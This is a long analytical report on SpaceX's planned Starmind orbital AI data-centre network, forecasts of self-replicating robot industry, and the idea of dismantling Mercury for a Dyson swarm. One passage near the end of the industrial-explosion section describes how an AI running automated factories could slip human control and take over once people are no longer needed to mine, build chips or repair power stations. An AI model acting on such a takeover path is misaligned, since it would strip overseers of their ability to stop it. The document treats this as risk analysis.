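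The launch programme is much further from anything that exists. Mediasat's *SpaceX reveals how its Starmind orbital data centers will look* (2026) puts each satellite's life at five years. To keep a million working, SpaceX would have to replace 200,000 a year, weighing up to 800,000 tonnes in total. Starship, SpaceX's large reusable rocket, would carry a reported estimate of 30 to 50 satellites per flight, so this would take 4,000 to 6,700 flights a year, or 11 to 18 a day. Rocket operators worldwide made just over 300 orbital launches in 2025. If the satellites reach their full weight, each Starship would also have to lift 120 to 200 tonnes.

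The deadlines would require an even higher rate for a while. If SpaceX does only what the licence demands, it must add 500,000 satellites between November 2038 and November 2040, and replace the 100,000 launched before late 2035, which wear out over the same two years. It would then have to launch 300,000 satellites a year, on up to 27 flights a day.

SpaceX's dates are earlier than the FCC's. Musk expects the first launches by the end of June 2027 and very large volumes in 2029, according to La Voce di Venezia's *Starmind*, while SpaceX says in its stock-market prospectus that deployment could start as early as 2028. The prospectus also warns that orbital data centres may not pay off, as finanzen.at's *SpaceX Wants Data Centers in Orbit and a Cell Network* (2026) notes. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk in a prospectus, so the warning doesn't mean SpaceX expects to fail. But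 the FCC's first deadline requires only one satellite within seven years, so SpaceX could keep its licence until 2035 without showing that the business works.

### What would have to come next

The News International's *Elon Musk reveals 'Starmind', SpaceX's planned AI satellite megaconstellation* quotes Musk repeating the "first step" line when he confirmed the network's name. He had described the later steps in a February 2026 update. SpaceX would first launch enough satellites to add 100 gigawatts (GW) of computing a year, and eventually 1 TW a year. Factories on the Moon would then build satellites from lunar material and launch them into space with a mass driver, an electromagnetic track that accelerates its load without a rocket.

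The satellites' short lives limit what each of these steps can achieve. If every satellite wears out after five years and the launch rate is constant, the network stops growing once it is five times the size of one year's launches. The table applies this to the October design, at 250 kW and 4 tonnes per satellite.

| Capacity launched each year | Satellites a year | Mass a year | Starship flights a day | Size at which the network stops growing |
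|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 GW (a million satellites) | 200,000 | 0.8 million tonnes | 11–18 | 0.25 TW |
| 100 GW | 400,000 | 1.6 million tonnes | 22–37 | 0.5 TW |
| 1 TW | 4 million | 16 million tonnes | 220–365 | 5 TW |

Even the 100 GW step needs two million satellites, twice what the FCC has authorised. It depends on Starship becoming fully reusable and flying like an airliner. SpaceX made the same assumption in March when it told the FCC that the rocket could lift "millions of tons of mass per year". At one rack of 72 processors per satellite, SpaceX would also need 29 million processors a year for this purpose alone, and it plans to make its own in a joint plant with Tesla, Musk's car company. Customers would also have to buy that much computing.

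The 1 TW step would multiply everything by ten, with a Starship leaving every four to seven minutes, day and night. The resulting 5 TW would equal a quarter of humanity's present energy use and raise K from 0.73 to 0.74. Lighter or longer-lived satellites would improve these figures, and SpaceX will presumably build some, but a tenfold improvement in both together would still leave the network far below Type I.

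Reaching Type I (10,000 TW) with satellites that last five years would take 2,000 TW of new capacity a year, or 32 billion tonnes of hardware. The plan therefore moves to the Moon, where there is no air resistance and escape takes about a twentieth as much energy per kilogram as from the Earth. The lunar step assumes machines that can mine, refine metals and make solar cells and chips far from any human workforce, and that can copy themselves until there are enough of them. Nearly all of the growth from Starmind to Type II therefore depends on self-replicating industry, which nobody has built and the FCC's licence does not cover.

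### The objections

The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* reports that Amazon, which is building a rival network of internet satellites, called the plan a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan". Amazon also argued that the plan would shut out competitors. SpaceX replied that these complaints contradict each other, and that Amazon had missed its own deployment targets. The complaints are compatible, though, because a company can fail to finish a network and still keep others away from the orbits or frequencies it has reserved. SpaceX's better answer is that it asked for no exclusive rights to any orbit. It will use radio only as a backup to its lasers, and has accepted that it may not interfere with other users of the band or claim protection from their interference. This also answers most of the complaint from Viasat, another satellite operator,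 which had assumed that every satellite would transmit by radio all the time.

The disagreement over collisions is more serious. Amazon warned of a "wall of satellites" that other companies' rockets would have to get through, and Viasat questioned how many satellites would fail. SpaceX answered that its network would occupy only 0.005% of the space between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 km. It got this figure by drawing a tube one kilometre across around each orbital path and adding up the volumes. The sum is correct, but most of the space in that range is at heights where Starmind would have no satellites. Within the two layers that the March layout uses, each less than 60 km thick, the share is about fifteen times higher.

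The volume satellites fill is a poor guide to the collision risk, because they move at about 7.5 km a second and sweep through far more space than they occupy. In the March layout, each sun-synchronous shell is a single ring of more than 11,000 satellites, one every four kilometres. Where a spacecraft crosses the ring at the satellites' height, a satellite 75 metres wide passes every half second. Satellites within a ring follow one another and need not cross paths, so the danger comes from satellites that fail and drift, and from other operators' spacecraft, which have to cross the rings somewhere.

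SpaceX's record counts in its favour. In March it had more than 10,000 satellites in orbit and said that only one was inactive. It tests new satellites at low altitude before raising them, steers away from possible collisions at a much lower level of risk than other operators do, and shares its satellites' positions about once an hour. It also argues that aviation once posed a comparable problem and became safe because every aircraft files a plan and broadcasts its position. It is uncertain how far this record applies to a network about ninety times larger, with heavier satellites in higher orbits. If one satellite in a thousand failed beyond recovery, each five-year generation would leave a thousand dead satellites weighing up to four tonnes each, and atmospheric drag would be slow to bring down those above 600 km.

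SpaceX gave the FCC results from high-speed impact tests. Based on these, it expected the thin, flexible solar wings to break up with little debris, according to *Орбита не резиновая*. The dense parts, such as the electronics, batteries and engines, are more dangerous. The FCC rejected the petitions from Amazon, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society, but it required SpaceX to report every six months on close approaches, course changes, failed satellites and re-entries (Qazinform, *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to one million satellites*, 2026). These reports will let regulators see problems develop if they do so gradually.

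Astronomers worry about the satellites' effect on the night sky. Some critics expect Starmind satellites to outnumber the visible stars. TechRadar's *'This will be a great asset to America and the world'* quotes the astrophysicist Adam Becker, who warned of light pollution and of collisions that set off further collisions. SpaceX says it is aiming for magnitude 7, which is slightly too faint for the naked eye and is the limit that several astronomical bodies recommend. That would help people looking up more than large telescopes, which can see objects millions of times fainter. The American Astronomical Society also worried about stray radio emissions, to which SpaceX gave the same answer as it gave Viasat, and about heat. Heat is the hardest problem to fix, because a radiator that sheds 250 kW must glow in the infrared. An operator can darken a satellite or tilt its panels to reflect less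 sunlight, but aiming the radiator away from the Earth only partly reduces the infrared glow that telescopes pick up.

Once the network reaches full size, burning up old satellites would release up to 800,000 tonnes of vapour and particles a year into the upper atmosphere. Scientists do not yet understand the effects well, and SpaceX has promised to deploy in phases and monitor them. Sending the satellites to graveyard orbits would spare the atmosphere, but the FCC's caution about debris pushes SpaceX towards burning them up, the option environmental groups like least.

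The FCC received about 1,500 comments but did not carry out a full environmental review. According to РБК-Україна's *SpaceX хоче вивести на орбіту мільйон супутників Starmind*, the FCC said that emissions from thousands of launches were beyond its authority. It also relied on an October policy change that treats activity in space as outside US territory and therefore outside the National Environmental Policy Act. SpaceX had argued for this reading in March, adding that other agencies already review launches. Those agencies do review launch sites and flights, but no one seems to be responsible for deciding whether the whole programme, from the first launch to the last re-entry, is acceptable.

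### Who chose the purpose

The FCC's role was narrow. Its order covers backup radio links in two bands, debris and deadlines. The lasers that carry almost all of the data need no frequency licence. None of the reported conditions concerns what the computers do, who may use them or how safe their AI systems must be. SpaceX chose AI computing as the satellites' purpose, and since it has its own AI business, it could be its own largest customer.

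The regulator was hardly neutral. In March, before the FCC had decided on the application, its chairman, Brendan Carr, wrote on X that Amazon should worry about its own late satellites instead of filing petitions against others. When he announced the approval, he credited President Trump and said that America was leading the world "into the era of super intelligence". The satellites would pass over nearly everyone outside the United States, but those people had no say beyond sending comments, as astronomers' organisations from Europe and elsewhere did. The Outer Space Treaty leaves supervision of SpaceX to the US government.

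Moving data centres to orbit also lets companies keep building AI infrastructure whether or not local officials and residents agree. On the ground, a data centre needs land, water, a grid connection and the consent of local officials, and residents in many parts of the United States have begun to oppose new ones over noise, pollution and electricity use. Nicolls said that limited resources at building sites make it hard to add large numbers of data centres on Earth, according to Naked Science. SpaceX sees orbit as a way to avoid that limit.

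Google is also exploring AI hardware in orbit, and the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with an Nvidia H100 processor in November 2025 and trained a small language model on it. Carr spoke of "many competitors". With more companies, no single owner would control all the computing in orbit, but each company would also have a reason to keep launching when the others did.

People could still stop Starmind, because it depends on rockets, factories and launch permits on Earth. If the flights ended, the network would wear out within about five years. While that holds, the main worry about control is that very few people would direct a large amount of computing, and governments have ways to deal with that if they choose to. Lunar factories would remove the safeguard of dependence on Earth, because machines would keep building satellites and launching them from the Moon.

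Musk told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he found it hard to imagine humans being in charge of AI once they had only about 1% of the combined intelligence. He hoped instead to give AI values that would lead it to spread intelligence through the universe. Nobody knows how to convert watts into a measure of intelligence, but all human brains together run on about 0.16 TW, less than Starmind would use at full size. Musk, who has the most say over the project, therefore expects its later stages to end in what this report calls subordination, and is relying on the machines' values to make the result good.

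## Robot factories that build more robot factories

SpaceX's plans beyond Starmind depend on machines that build more machines. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a research note for the think tank Forethought, considers how fast such growth could be on Earth once AI can do all the thinking that physical work requires. It estimates that robots and the factories that make them could double in number about once a year at first, and later much faster. If humanity's energy use also doubled once a year, and nothing else limited it, it would reach Type I in nine years and the Sun's output in 44.

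### Three stages

Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to follow an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. Developers can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as they have trained it, but manufacturers would need years to turn even a perfect robot design into millions of robots. Robot technology also improves more slowly, with its efficiency doubling perhaps every one to four years, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms.

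At first, AI would direct human workers, who might carry cameras and microphones so that it could watch and advise them as they work. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that bringing average workers closer to the level of the best would double output, and that running average firms as well as the best ones would triple it. Office workers who had lost their jobs to AI would move into manual work, doubling output again. Together, these gains would multiply output by 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to ten. That seems high for existing machines and buildings. Better instructions do not get more steel out of a furnace that is already full, and running plants at night would make up only part of the difference. Much of the increase would require new equipment.

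Robots would then take over the physical work as well, and together with their factories they would become self-replicating, so the number of human workers would no longer limit growth. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, and Davidson and Hadshar think the doubling time could fall to about one year without any new physical technology.

In the last stage, very small machines would assemble things on the scale of atoms. Small things can copy themselves faster than large ones. Under ideal conditions, a population of fruit flies can double in about a day, while rats take about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore suggest that machines might eventually double in days or weeks. They first called this an upper bound, but Davidson withdrew that description in the online discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, because AI might design something that doubles faster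 than anything evolution has produced, while fruit flies may be too simple to rebuild an economy. Nobody has built machines of this kind, so this stage is far more speculative than the one before it.

### Two estimates of a one-year doubling

Davidson and Hadshar's preferred estimate of the doubling time compares the value of factories with the value of what they produce. In 2022 US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (Their note misprints both figures as billions.) If all of that output had been more buildings and equipment, the stock would have doubled in 2.1 years (5.4/2.6). Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which would lengthen the doubling time, and human labour makes up about half the cost of new equipment. But automated factories could run day and night, and Davidson and Hadshar think better management by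 AI could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their final estimate is a year or less.

Their other estimate is of how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back the cost of building it. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and, directed by AI, produce twice as much per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

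Davidson and Hadshar point out that this estimate is too optimistic, because the price of a robot today covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. Manufacturers normally spread the cost of a factory over about ten years. If the robot population doubles every year, that cost has to be spread over one year instead, which makes the factory's share of each robot's cost ten times higher. Building a factory in weeks would also be extremely expensive, if it is possible at all. These corrections lengthen the doubling time to between one and two years, though free AI labour in design and management might then halve it.

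Both methods assume that people reinvest everything the machines produce. Davidson acknowledged in the online discussion that only about 20% of output goes into investment today, and that doublings would take five times as long if that share stayed the same. Type I would then be 45 years away. The manufacturing estimate also leaves out the mines and power stations that supply the factories and would have to grow with them.

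### How learning would shorten the doubling time

Manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. A learning curve, or experience curve, measures this by how many times production must double before the cost halves. The figure is about three for the economy as a whole, according to research that Davidson and Hadshar cite, and between one and ten for many industries. Davidson and Hadshar have no reliable figure for robots and assume it is between one and five. If robots cost half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many, so the number of robots doubles in half the time.

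Suppose the first doublings take a year each, and every three doublings halve the cost and with it the doubling time. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the next three take nine months. Type I would then be 5.25 years away instead of nine. But the same rule puts all 44 doublings within six years, with the machines at the end doubling every half hour. Davidson and Hadshar get a similarly absurd result when they extend their fastest learning curve until robots use 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which is about 10¹⁶ watts, or Type I. By then the robots would be doubling in less than a second.

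The rule must therefore eventually fail, though it may hold for several doublings first. Davidson doubts that smarter AI would make the curve permanently steeper. If AI learned ten times as much from each robot it built, he would expect a single jump in progress, followed by the usual curve. Another participant replied that better engineers often get something right the first time, so they may need far fewer trials.

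### Binder's calculation

Damon Binder, who trained as a physicist and works for the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), helped suggest the comparison between factories and their output. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) includes mines, power stations and every other industry in a single calculation. It uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, to within a couple of percentage points.

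Binder's tables divide the economy into 398 industries. He combines them with data on how much equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out, then looks for the highest growth rate at which every industry could still get what it needs. In a growing economy that reinvests everything, production has to cover three uses:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the output of each industry. Ax is what the industries use up in production, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gKx is the new equipment needed to grow at the rate g. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the maximum g for such an economy and the mix of industries that achieves it.

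An invented economy with two industries, factories and power stations, shows how this works. The factories contain 50 units of machinery. Each year they make 100 new units and use 25 units of energy. The power stations supply that energy and need 6 units of machinery for each unit they supply in a year, or 150 in all, so the economy has 200 units of machinery. If a tenth wears out each year, 20 of the 100 new units replace it and the other 80 can be used for growth. The growth rate is 80/200, or 0.4 a year, and with continuous growth the economy doubles in 0.69/0.4, or about 1.7 years.

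If power stations needed only half as much machinery, the economy would need only 125 units to make 100 a year and would double in one year. Halving the machinery in the factories instead would cut the doubling time only to 1.5 years, because power stations hold three-quarters of the equipment. If people consumed half of the spare machinery, or traded it for things they wanted, the original economy would double every 3.5 years.

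In a real economy, new factories are of little use without workers to run them. Binder first treats labour as free, then adds the cost of robots and computers and several other sources of delay.

| Included in the calculation | Doubling time with plants staffed day and night | Doubling time with plants that never stop |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months | 6 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 11 months | 7 months |
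| Costlier mining and fuel | 12 months | 7 months |
| Construction and delivery time | 14 months | 9 months |
| Some output goes to consumers | 26 months | 15 months |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the two columns, since even robots would have to stop machines for maintenance. His main estimate is therefore that the economy would double about once a year if people reinvested everything, and he gets similar results from other rich countries' tables. In the fastest-growing economy, construction would rise from 5% of output today to nearly 20%, and machinery from 1% to 17%.

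Robots make little difference to the result if they cost $30,000 each, as Binder assumes. At $30 an hour, a robot that worked around the clock would do $260,000 of work a year and repay its cost in six weeks. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), a shorter article, claims that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth significantly, although his own table suggests it would, with the doubling time rising from 11 months to 18. Growth would still be extremely fast, but nine doublings would take five years longer.

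The calculation assumes today's production methods, which suit an economy where labour is expensive. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder adapts them to cheap robots. Offices and drivers' cabs would be unnecessary. Machines could be lighter and wear out sooner, because a machine that lasts 30 years has little advantage when the economy doubles every year. Some factories could return to the methods of 1947, which used more workers and less equipment. Binder estimates that these changes would shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months, though he is much less sure of some of them than of others.

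### Why energy is the tightest bottleneck

Energy production is the hardest part of the economy to expand with current technology. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the change from today's economy. In that model, the output of machinery and metals doubles within months, but electricity and other utilities take years. Power stations need a lot of equipment for each unit of output, as in the two-industry example, and the energy industry is already large, so doubling it takes far more new equipment than doubling the small industry that makes machine tools. Every industry needs energy, so factories cannot outgrow the supply for long.

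Fossil fuels give the fastest growth at first, but Binder calculates that building the equipment for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the world's oil reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning it would have disastrous effects on the climate. All else equal, switching to solar power and batteries lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18, and switching to nuclear lengthens it to 17. The solar estimate may be too optimistic because it includes only four hours of battery storage, which is less than a night.

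A solar-powered economy also faces a limit on how fast it can grow, even if labour and machines cost nothing, because its panels have to generate the energy used to make new ones. Today's panels take roughly a year to generate as much energy as their manufacture used. If all of their output went into making more panels, the stock would double in about eight months. Using any of the energy for other purposes would slow this down. Thinner panels with a shorter life would take less time to generate the energy used to make them, so the minimum doubling time would fall as designs improved.

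### From one doubling to nine

The one-year figure assumes an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The United States now makes too many consumer goods and too few machines, so its first doublings would be slower. If half of output goes into investment and new equipment takes six months to install, Binder finds that energy output doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. After that, he expects an economy that reinvests half its output to double every 20 months. Nine doublings would then take about 18 years and 44 doublings about 77 years, instead of the 9 and 44 years that yearly doubling would take. This is still much faster than Jiang's group projects, with Type I reached in 2371.

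These longer figures assume that American data apply to the whole world and that nothing changes along the way. But well before Type I, industry on Earth would reach the limits on heat and land and have to expand into space, for which there are no input-output tables.

Construction time becomes more important as growth speeds up. Binder uses a simple formula for an economy whose equipment could grow at a rate r if it began working immediately, but in fact starts after a delay L:

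g = r e^(−gL)

With no construction delay, equipment that can build two copies of itself a year doubles in about four months. A six-month delay raises the doubling time to seven months, and a two-year delay raises it to 14. If the equipment became ten times as productive but the two-year delay remained, the doubling time would fall only to six months. Doubling in days or weeks therefore requires construction to take days or weeks too, however productive the equipment is.

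Chip factories could be especially slow to multiply, since the most advanced ones take years to build and depend on very specialised tools. Binder's tables put all kinds of chips into the same industry, so they cannot show a shortage of the best ones. He also relies on a rough estimate that a computer needs to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second to match a human brain. On that basis, a server with eight AI processors replaces about 130 workers. But plausible estimates span four orders of magnitude. If matching a brain took a hundred times as much computing, the same server would replace little more than one worker and take about five years to pay for itself. Computing would then hold growth back until chips or AI systems became much more efficient.

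Demand could also run out. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's output, which would justify three or four doublings. Demand for the other five or six could come from competition between states or companies, or from AI systems with open-ended goals.

Governments could prevent the growth altogether. Binder thinks regulation would slow it but probably not stop it, because a country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than one that did not. He also told Forethought that this competition makes it hard for anyone to keep growth low. His argument is convincing for bans in a single country or state, but less so for limits on advanced chips, which come from a few companies and which governments could restrict together.

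### Why most economists expect less

The Nobel laureate economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add only about 1% to US output over ten years. Binder objects that this essentially assumes AI will stay at its 2023 level for the whole decade. Other forecasts have since become more optimistic. According to *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the US president's annual economic report, economists are reconsidering their long-term projections.

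Companies are already investing as if a boom were coming. The five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 are about twice that. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses this spending to estimate the size of the boom companies expect, since the firms risk bankruptcy if their profits do not grow to match. Those expectations could be wrong, and even a large boom could fall far short of yearly doubling.

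Past growth gives some support to both sides. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* describes a feedback loop in which new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when families in richer countries began having fewer children. Robots and AI systems could restore it, because a richer economy could build more of them.

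The Industrial Revolution is another possible precedent. *Explosive growth from substitution* points out that land rents stayed almost flat after 1750, even though population, wages and capital all grew quickly. This was probably because coal and steam power had made the economy less dependent on land. Automation might likewise make it less dependent on labour. But the earlier change took generations, so it does not establish that the next one would be quick.

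*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, defines explosive growth as a year in which world output rises more than 30% above its previous peak. An economy growing steadily at that rate would double every 2.6 years. The review warns against high confidence, partly because the predictions apply economic models far outside the conditions they were tested in. The same criticism applies to Binder. His tables record an economy in which machines and workers grow together slowly, but he uses them to describe one that has no workers and doubles every year.

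The most important objection comes from Jones and Tonetti, two Stanford economists, who argue that production is like a chain with weak links, in which the tasks machines cannot yet do well hold back everything else. When they apply their model to the past but allow no further tasks to be automated, productivity growth falls sharply, even though the machines keep improving. In their projection of AI's effects, growth eventually explodes, but output is only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060.

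Binder replies that people freed from automated tasks could move to the remaining ones. If humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short, and by then AI would probably have learned the last tasks. This is a good answer for the first four doublings, but for the 500-fold growth to Type I, humans could be needed for no more than one task in 500. Jones and Tonetti roughly estimate that, historically, about 2% of the tasks not yet automated become automated each year. At that rate, getting to one in 500 would take more than 300 years. If AI raised the rate to 20%, it would take 28 years.

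The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Acemoglu, Jones and Tonetti are concerned with the whole economy, including teaching, nursing and haircuts. Binder measures physical output, and the argument requires AI to take over only the industries that supply one another with machines, materials and energy. If those industries doubled every year, their products would become so cheap that gross domestic product (GDP), which weights goods by price, might rise much more slowly. Binder's measure is more relevant here because the Kardashev scale is based on power use. A weak link in chip-making would slow the construction of power stations, unlike one in nursing.

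The main question is whether machines will be able to do practically every task in heavy industry. Binder assumes in his tables that they will, so the tables cannot answer it. A reader who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, fairly commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals little about how likely it is. Binder says that today's AI is not close to doing everything a human can do remotely, and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed. Robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, which is real progress, but they are still a long way from running a mine or a chip factory alone.

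### When it could begin

Binder says nobody knows whether AI able to do all human cognitive work will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and he considers a few years' delay in adopting it unimportant by comparison. If industry became fully automated when that AI arrived, the 18-year path would reach Type I energy in 2048 or 2068. If automation instead continued at its historical pace, reaching Type I energy would take centuries.

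Robots are likely to lag behind the AI that controls them. By 2025 manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total, according to Davidson and Hadshar. The research organisation Epoch AI thinks they could plausibly make 5 to 15 million a year in 2030, but only if demand rises very steeply. Other machines, such as self-driving excavators and robotic arms, could do much of the work. Still, the first years of an industrial explosion would probably be slow enough for everyone to see it coming.

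### Outgrowing everyone else

A country that started with a tenth of the world's industry and doubled its industry every year would outproduce all other countries combined after a little more than three years, if they grew by 3% a year. With Binder's slower start, it would take about nine years. A rival that began two years later and then doubled just as quickly would stay at a quarter of the leader's output.

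In Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether this would make one country dominant. They suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could be equivalent to a 30-year technological lead, which would be enough to win a war. This may overstate the advantage, because twice as many factories of the same design would produce twice as many weapons but not necessarily better ones, and a smaller country with nuclear weapons might still deter an attack. An economy hundreds of times larger would have a greater advantage, since it could afford far more research as well as far more weapons.

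Davidson and MacAskill also think authoritarian governments might have an advantage, so a country could lose the race to develop advanced AI and still win the industrial one. One reason is that such governments can force people to save. Binder's figures suggest that a country that invested half its output would quadruple its energy production in 6.6 years, compared with 8.5 years for one that invested 30%. Investing more than about 70% would bring almost no further gain, because factories for machinery and metals cannot expand any faster. Fast building permits might help almost as much as higher investment. If equipment took a year to install instead of six months, the first doubling would come 1.5 years later.

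A single company could also have a very large effect. In a simplified model, Binder supposes that investors put 0.1% of US output each year into a self-sufficient robot industry that reinvests everything it makes. After about 12 years, this industry would produce as much as the whole existing economy. The investment would be roughly $30 billion a year, well below the average spending of the five largest technology firms in 2025. The company would still need land, materials and the government's permission, so officials would have years to intervene. But the longer they waited, the more the country would depend on the company's output.

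The owners of such an industry might also lose control of the AI that ran it. Today, an AI system that turned against people would depend on them to mine its metals, make its chips and repair its power stations. This dependence would continue in the first of Davidson and Hadshar's stages, when human workers could refuse to follow the AI's instructions. Once robots could do all of this work, such a refusal would have no effect. Davidson and Hadshar warn that a faster industrial explosion could let AI overthrow humanity sooner, because many possible routes to a takeover involve AI controlling new physical infrastructure.

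The tasks that machines could not yet do would give people some protection. If chip-making still needed skilled human technicians, they could stop the system from growing, and eventually from running at all, by refusing to work. But relying on people for these tasks would also delay Type I, so companies and governments trying to grow as quickly as possible would have a strong incentive to automate them.

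## Taking Mercury apart to surround the Sun with solar collectors

The Sun gives off 38 billion times as much power as a Type I civilisation would use, and nearly all of it misses the planets. Collecting it would take a huge area of equipment in space. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, proposed taking the material from Mercury. They calculated that machines could dismantle the planet in 31 years, which would make Type II achievable within a human lifetime.

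### Dyson's swarm

The idea of surrounding a star goes back to Dyson's 1960 paper *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, which considered how far an industrial species might expand. Dyson reasoned that matter and energy set the final limits, and used the solar system as his example. At 1% growth a year, population and industry would grow a trillionfold in about 3,000 years. Taking apart a planet the size of Jupiter would use as much energy as the Sun gives off in 800 years. Spread around the Sun at twice the Earth's distance, Jupiter's mass would form a layer two to three metres thick, which Dyson thought people could live on. He wanted astronomers to look for the infrared glow of aliens who had already done this, and did not predict that humanity would do it.

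Dyson wrote of a "shell" and an "artificial biosphere", and many readers imagined a solid ball. *Dyson Spheres* (Wright, 2020) recounts that he corrected the mistake within months of the paper. Replying to letters about the paper, Dyson called a solid shell "mechanically impossible" and said he meant a swarm of objects, each on its own orbit. He later blamed science fiction writers for the mistake in an interview for Web of Stories' *The Dyson sphere*.

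A solid shell around the Sun would drift and buckle. In a uniform, closed shell, the gravitational pull between the shell and the star cancels out in every direction, and so does the pressure of sunlight, so a slight push would set the shell drifting until it hit the star. The shell would buckle because it could not stay up by orbiting, as a planet does. Its poles cannot orbit, so it would have to hold itself up like a dome. Wright calculates that a shell ten metres thick would need a material about a billion times stiffer than any known. *Ringworlds And Dyson Spheres Can Be Stable* (Cowing, 2025) reports that a shell need not drift in a system with two large masses, but that would not stop it from buckling.

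In a swarm, each collector orbits independently and carries no load, so it can be extremely light. But collectors can block one another's light. According to *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023), collectors on random orbits intercept a share 1 − e^(−τ) of the starlight, where τ is their total area divided by the area of the sphere they occupy. Collectors with the same total area as the sphere would catch only 63% of the light, and catching 99% would take 4.6 times that area. Carefully arranged orbits would catch more light with the same collector area.

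### The plan for Mercury

Mercury is close to the Sun, rich in metal and small enough that material can be launched from it easily. Pulling it apart completely against its own gravity would take 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, the energy the Sun gives off in 79 minutes. Armstrong and Sandberg propose starting with a small solar array on the surface to power mines and electromagnetic mass drivers like the one SpaceX wants on the Moon. Factories in space would turn the launched material into collectors, which would orbit the Sun at about Mercury's distance and beam power back to the planet for more mining.

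| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| First power source | 1 square kilometre of panels on Mercury |
| Share of the planet suitable for collectors | one half |
| Share of the sunlight that reaches Mercury as usable power | one third |
| Share of that power spent on lifting material | one tenth |
| Time to turn material into a working collector | five years |

Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, would be 3.92 kilograms per square metre, the same as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg consider this ample, since they expect most of each collector to be a reflective film a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a frame of struts. These mirrors would focus sunlight on engines or solar cells in space.

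On these assumptions, Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of the loss in the last four years. This schedule comes from a preprint dated March 2013. Readers who compared the preprint with the version published in *Acta Astronautica* found that the published version reduces the whole section on launching, including the Mercury plan, to one paragraph. Few people who quote the 31-year figure mention that it is an illustration from a draft.

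### Why almost everything happens at the end

Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 megajoules. Only a tenth of the power goes into lifting, so each kilogram uses 90 megajoules in all. That kilogram eventually provides 0.13 square metres of collector, which delivers about 380 watts and so produces 90 megajoules in less than three days. Energy therefore hardly limits the plan after the first few years, and the main delay is the five years it takes to make the collector.

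The formula that Binder uses for construction delays, g = r e^(−gL), gives the growth rate g. Here r is 135 a year, because each year a collector produces 135 times the energy needed to build it, and L is the five-year delay. This gives g = 0.98 a year, or a doubling every eight and a half months. Five years before the dismantling finished, more than 99% of Mercury would still be there. About 98% of the planet would be removed in the last four years, and almost two-thirds in the last year.

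| Time to make a collector | Doubling time | Time to dismantle Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.3 months | 10 years |
| 2 years | 4 months | 17 years |
| 5 years | 8.5 months | 35 years |
| 10 years | 15 months | 62 years |

With a five-year cycle, this simplified calculation gives 35 years, slightly more than Armstrong and Sandberg found. The schedule depends much less on energy than on production time. Spending 1% of the power on lifting instead of 10% would lengthen it to 58 years, about as much as doubling the production time would. Armstrong and Sandberg are right that the number of cycles stays small as long as the feedback works.

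More seriously, the model tracks energy and a delay but not machinery. In the final year, the mass drivers would have to launch about seven trillion tonnes into space every second. Humanity now extracts roughly 100 billion tonnes of material a year. Mines, refineries and launchers would have to multiply as fast as the collectors, and something would have to build them. Sandberg has since said that his main difficulty is working out how many of each machine to build at each moment. Binder's tables can be used to work this out for factories on Earth, but nobody has comparable data for Mercury.

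Going from one square kilometre of panels to a full sphere takes 55 doublings. If a complete space industry doubled once a year, as Binder estimates for robot factories on Earth, this would take 55 years. That is still a short time, so the missing machinery does not by itself make the plan unworkable.

### A planet hotter than the Sun

Heat is a bigger problem. Near the end of the schedule, the collectors would be sending about 10²⁴ watts to Mercury. If all of that became heat at the surface, the planet would have to reach about 22,000 K to radiate it away, nearly four times the temperature of the Sun's surface, and the machinery would vaporise long before then.

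*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post, makes this objection with an even higher temperature, 97,000 K. That figure is too high because it assumes the Sun's entire output reaches Mercury, when most of the collectors would still be under construction as the last of the planet was removed. The objection still holds, because rock and iron melt at around 2,000 K and boil at around 3,000 K, and the most heat-resistant material the post considers, tantalum hafnium carbide, melts at about 4,000 K.

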